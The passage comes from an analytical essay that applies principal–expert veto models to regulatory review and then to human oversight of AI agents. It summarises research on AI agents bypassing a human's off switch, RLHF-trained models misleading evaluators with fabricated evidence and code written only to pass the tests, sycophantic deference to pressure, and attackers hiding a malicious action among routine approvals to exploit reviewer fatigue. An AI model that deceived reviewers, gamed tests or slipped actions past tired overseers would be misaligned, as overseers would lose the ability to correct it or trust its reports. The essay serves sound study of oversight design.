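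The students behaved less strategically than the theory predicts. Under full transparency, poorly informed members should never change position before the final vote, but 31 percent did. Observers were too generous, sometimes giving credit even to members who had clearly voted wrongly. But the students' pay depended entirely on their reputation. Real committee members usually care about the decision too, so they might distort it less. The experiment gives good evidence that concern for reputation can change decisions, but its committees had no reviewer, so it can't show what a veto adds.

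### Courts, Congress and the White House

None of these studies tests the veto model on a government agency. A study of Congress examines the related question of when a legislature gives up its power to amend. The US House of Representatives can consider a bill under a closed rule, which prevents members from amending it on the floor. Using records of members' votes, *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) found that the House was less likely to use a closed rule when the bill's sponsor had more extreme preferences.

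This fits the idea that a principal gives more freedom to experts whose goals are close to its own. It could also be explained by the influence of party leaders, who have a large say over the rules for debate and may favour sponsors they can rely on. The result concerns how the House chooses a rule, so it can't show whether that choice changes the bills sponsors write.

Recent changes in judicial review should make a test possible for agencies. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. As *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains, they may still consider the agency's view and give weight to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is.

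If this makes courts more willing to strike down rules they dislike, then under the model some agencies will propose different rules, even if the share that courts strike down hardly changes. Whether agencies would appease or exaggerate depends on which rules the courts treat most harshly. Agencies gain from exaggerating only when a stricter rule can survive review and a moderate one can't.

Another recent doctrine makes that less likely. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes the growing use of the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Because it puts the largest rules at greatest risk, an agency that fears it should propose less. This suggests that agencies will appease more than they exaggerate, although that is a prediction and not a finding.

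In February 2025, President Trump extended review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs to the significant rules of independent agencies, most of which had been exempt. Researchers could also compare how these agencies' proposals changed with how proposals changed in departments that were already under review.

The effect of review would be hard to isolate, because the president also removed several members of independent agencies in 2025. New leaders who share the president's goals would propose different rules even if nobody reviewed them. The reviewing office can also negotiate changes to a rule without rejecting it, so a count of rejected rules would miss much of its influence. The workplace safety officials who asked for full pay so that they would have something to concede were exaggerating to this kind of reviewer. But that is one anecdote, and it involves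 bargaining over the content of a rule rather than a simple veto.

None of the work discussed here uses the 2024 ruling or the 2025 order to test the model, though such studies may exist elsewhere. Comparing an agency's first draft with its final rule may not show the full effect of review, because officials who expect review may already have adjusted the first draft. For *The Accountable Bureaucrat*, Bernstein and Rodriguez interviewed agency officials about their work, including their dealings with the White House. In similar interviews, researchers could ask officials which rules they would have proposed if nobody had been able to block them, though officials might not answer candidly, especially if they had exaggerated.

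## What do these results imply for the oversight of AI systems?

Researchers can give an AI system the same case hundreds of times under different kinds of review, whereas nobody can ask the Department of Transportation to write the camera rule twice, once subject to court review and once not. AI systems are also becoming a common kind of expert. Coding agents, for example, run commands and edit files for developers, and many ask for approval before a risky step.

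### Who plays which part

Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete forty old database tables. The developer who approves or rejects the request is the principal, and the agent is the expert. The state is whether any working program still uses the tables. The agent may know this from reading all the code, whereas the developer has seen only the request. If the developer says no, the tables stay, so the default is that nothing changes. That default isn't always harmless, since rejecting a proposal to fix a security hole would leave the hole open.

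The source of an agent's bias is harder to identify. Training can leave an agent with a tendency its user doesn't share, even though it has no career or political views. For instance, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks may delete more than a careful user would like. The company that deploys the agent may also want something different from the person who approves its actions.

During training, a rejected answer earns a lower reward, which makes the model less likely to produce similar answers. After training, a rejection does not change the model unless developers use it to train the model further. An agent's response to review therefore depends heavily on the people who rated its answers during training, who may have been more hurried or easier to please than the person who now has the veto.

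Turner's expert cares about both the policy and the penalty for a veto. Exaggeration requires an agent with some goal besides approval, so a model whose training rewarded only approval would have no reason to exaggerate. It would propose whatever the reviewer was most likely to accept. Such a model is closer to Prat's officials, who care only about how able they look.

Many AI products also give people more than a veto. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Other forms of oversight let people edit a proposed action or redirect an agent partway. For example, a developer who can cut the list of tables to delete from forty to three doesn't have to choose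 between deleting too many and deleting none.

### The off-switch game

The department can't issue a rule that the court has struck down, but a capable machine might be able to act without permission. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would gain from letting a human keep the veto.

In their model, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

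Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.7 probability of being worth 10 to the human and a 0.3 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows their own wishes will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

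Human error weakens this result. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting in the example is worth 7 − 10q, so the robot should wait only if q is below 30 percent. If the robot were 95 percent sure that the action was good, it should wait only if q were below 5 percent. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But an overconfident robot will bypass people who could have corrected it, and an underconfident one is of little use, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent a machine's uncertainty accurately.

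### When the machine has private information too

The human in that game knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) studies what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't.

In the main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant has code that works on only one of them, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0 to both the person and the assistant.

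| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the person can't tell which code it has. They do best to approve if they have the new system and refuse if they have the old one, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is for the new system, so they approve only if they have that system, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. Under the best plan, the assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and has the same goals as the assistant.

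Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the person at first knows only the first digit of their version, and under the best plan the assistant always asks. Once the person knows the full version number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking under the best plan. The average payoff still rises, from 1 to 1.33.

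If the assistant could instead say which code it has, always asking would be worth 2, because the code would run exactly when it works. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to report everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But a more limited channel can reduce deference, because it may carry just enough information to allow a new plan in which the assistant acts alone more often.

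### The assumption that separates the models

In both off-switch games, the human and the machine get the same payoff from every outcome. The machine may be unsure what the human wants, or the human may be unsure of the facts, but neither would gain by misleading the other. In the veto model, the expert knows what both sides want, and the two sides want different things in the same state. Private information leads to exaggeration only when the two sides' goals also differ.

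Suppose the assistant in the file example can report which code it has, but also gets a private bonus of 2 whenever its code runs, perhaps because its training rewarded completed tasks. It then does better to run old-system code without asking, and the person's average payoff falls from 2 to 1.75. With a bonus of 6, the assistant never asks, so the person never gets to use their veto and their average payoff falls to 0.5.

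Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They compare their robot to an employee in a principal–agent model, but say that an artificial agent has no inherent conflict with the human. In their account, misalignment arises because designers can't specify the right reward for every situation in advance. Designers do aim to build a machine without conflicting interests, but if they get the reward wrong, they may produce one that is confident and mistaken about what people want. For the purposes of the veto model, such a machine is biased, and the theorem about waiting doesn't apply to it.

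*The Oversight Game* (2025) allows the human and the AI to have different rewards. The AI chooses whether to act or ask, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee, and the human can't override an AI that acts without asking. But both sides have full information, as *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) points out. In that later model, only the human knows her preferences, and only the AI knows how good its proposal is.

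### What training on approval does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way to train language models. People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. This rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not the answers are right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to mislead their evaluators. The models were small and are now several years old. One set answered questions about long stories, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Another wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their work more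 often and were more likely to accept wrong answers.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general human preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence on the stories, and on the programming task they wrote tangled code that failed the full set of tests but passed the few that evaluators thought of.

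The story results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model never saw the stories, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The training process also cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so the corrected model's remaining errors could also be more persuasive.

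In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argue that such cuts are common in practice and that real reviewers don't have time to check long texts either. That may be true of many reviewers, but it makes the experiment a study of training with very poor supervision, whereas the original paper presented the setup as standard practice. The programming result looks more reliable. Training also cut short about 30 percent of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

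The dispute fits the veto model quite well. In that model, review can leave the principal worse off only if the review can't tell the states apart. In the corrected experiment, a reward model that could check answers against the story rewarded correct ones, and the incentive to persuade did much less damage.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why approval can favour agreement over accuracy when a user holds a false belief. In its analysis, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time before training, and the reward for every agreeing answer is 1 higher than for every correction. After training, the model will agree about 40 percent of the time if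 β is 1, and about 65 percent if β is 2.

In tests, publicly available reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with a false belief than to answers that corrected it on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of many answers increased agreement with the false belief. On the rest it reduced agreement, so optimising for approval doesn't always make answers worse.

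Current models still respond to a reviewer's displeasure, though unevenly. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had models play a senior associate at an audit firm who estimates an account balance. After each estimate, someone said without evidence that it was too high or too low. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting, including OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models.

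An objection from the partner in charge of the audit shifted the average estimate significantly in nine of the 12. Wang measured the shifts as a share of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's. Compared with a neutral request to confirm the estimate, the partner's objection moved Claude Sonnet 5.5 by about 24 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5 by about 5, while GPT-6 Astra showed no significant change. The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost entirely towards the more cautious estimate, but Sonnet moved in whichever direction the partner pushed. Most models resisted the client's finance chief. A hint about promotion made them less likely to revise, and they described it as a threat to their independence.

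A model that gives way like this can defeat the purpose of review. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if a model has learned to treat a challenge as a sign of error, it may defer to a person who is mistaken. But Wang's models changed their estimates after hearing an objection, whereas an expert that appeases or exaggerates changes its proposal before the principal responds. A closer test would be to tell the model beforehand what the reviewer wants and compare its first estimate with the one it gives when nobody will review it.

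### Tired reviewers

Even an agent that never adjusts its proposals can overwhelm the person who has to approve them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval make reviewers less careful until they approve by reflex, often long before any visible failure.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for coding agents. A filter gives each of 125 proposed actions a risk score, allows the low-scoring ones and escalates the rest to a simulated human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent.

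Safety rises and then falls as the filter escalates a larger share of actions. Dangerous actions go ahead unseen if it escalates too few, but escalating too many exhausts the reviewer before many of the dangerous ones arrive.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through under full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
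| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan is clear that the rise and fall follow from a pattern of fatigue that was assumed, not measured in real reviewers. The actions were also unusually hard to judge, which is why so many dangerous ones got through even at the best setting. The simulation shows that more review can reduce safety even when nobody behaves strategically, but it doesn't show that a real team should escalate 64 percent of its agent's actions.

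Fatigue and strategic distortion need different remedies. A rested reviewer, or one with fewer requests to read, would catch more of Turan's dangerous actions. In the veto model, the principal never tires and judges every proposal as well as its information allows, but still accepts the exaggerated rule. Extra staff would help only if they could learn the state. An experimenter could measure fatigue by giving reviewers the same proposals at different workloads, and distortion by keeping the workload fixed and varying whether the agent expects review.

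An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer tires after 25 reviews. If a filter escalates 88 percent of routine actions, the malicious one gets through 40 percent of the time after 50 routine actions. With a filter that escalates 26 percent of them, the reviewer doesn't tire until about 100 routine actions.

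In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded principal could gain because the expert worked harder when it expected less interference. That benefit depends on the expert's choices being reasonably good for the principal, so overseers can't count on it when one of an AI system's proposals is an attack.

Some companies already try to ration human attention. The Singapore Consensus cites Microsoft's view that agents should escalate only uncertain or high-impact actions. It also reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often.

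### Where an AI system differs from a government department

Unlike a court, which has to take the department's goals as they are, an AI developer can try to change the agent's goals, and this may do more good than redesigning the veto. Shapira and colleagues, for example, derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the example above, where every agreeing answer earns 1 too much, the penalty is 1. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they haven't yet tested this smallest penalty in training.

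Developers can also test an agent on cases where they know the right answer, with and without a reviewer, and check whether moderate proposals are missing, which would indicate exaggeration. Wang recommends a similar pressure test before an organisation starts using an agent. The results apply only to the agent and situations tested, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

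Another advantage is that AI systems can be inspected, though this has been of limited use so far. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small program meant to detect flawed output from a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but was little better than chance on the model that had learned to persuade evaluators. Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, but rewarding the model for reasoning that looks acceptable can make that reasoning less informative.

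These advantages make it easier to reduce an agent's bias, and so to trust it with more decisions. But the possibility of irreversible harm is a reason to delegate less. In the three-state model, an expert with full delegation can miss the principal's target by at most the size of its bias. An agent with access to a company's servers could do far more damage, and that damage might be impossible to undo.

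In the main exaggeration example, review raises the principal's expected loss from 0.36 to 0.445. Suppose the agent occasionally makes a proposal that would cause the principal a loss of 100 on the same scale, and that a reviewer would always stop it. If this happens more than about once in 1,200 proposals, the principal is better off keeping the veto, despite the exaggeration. If the reviewer catches only half of these proposals, the threshold is about one in 600. The theory alone is therefore not a reason to remove human review, even where review distorts most of what the agent proposes. Whether to keep review depends on how often the agent would do something disastrous and how reliably the reviewer would notice, which the veto model doesn't include.
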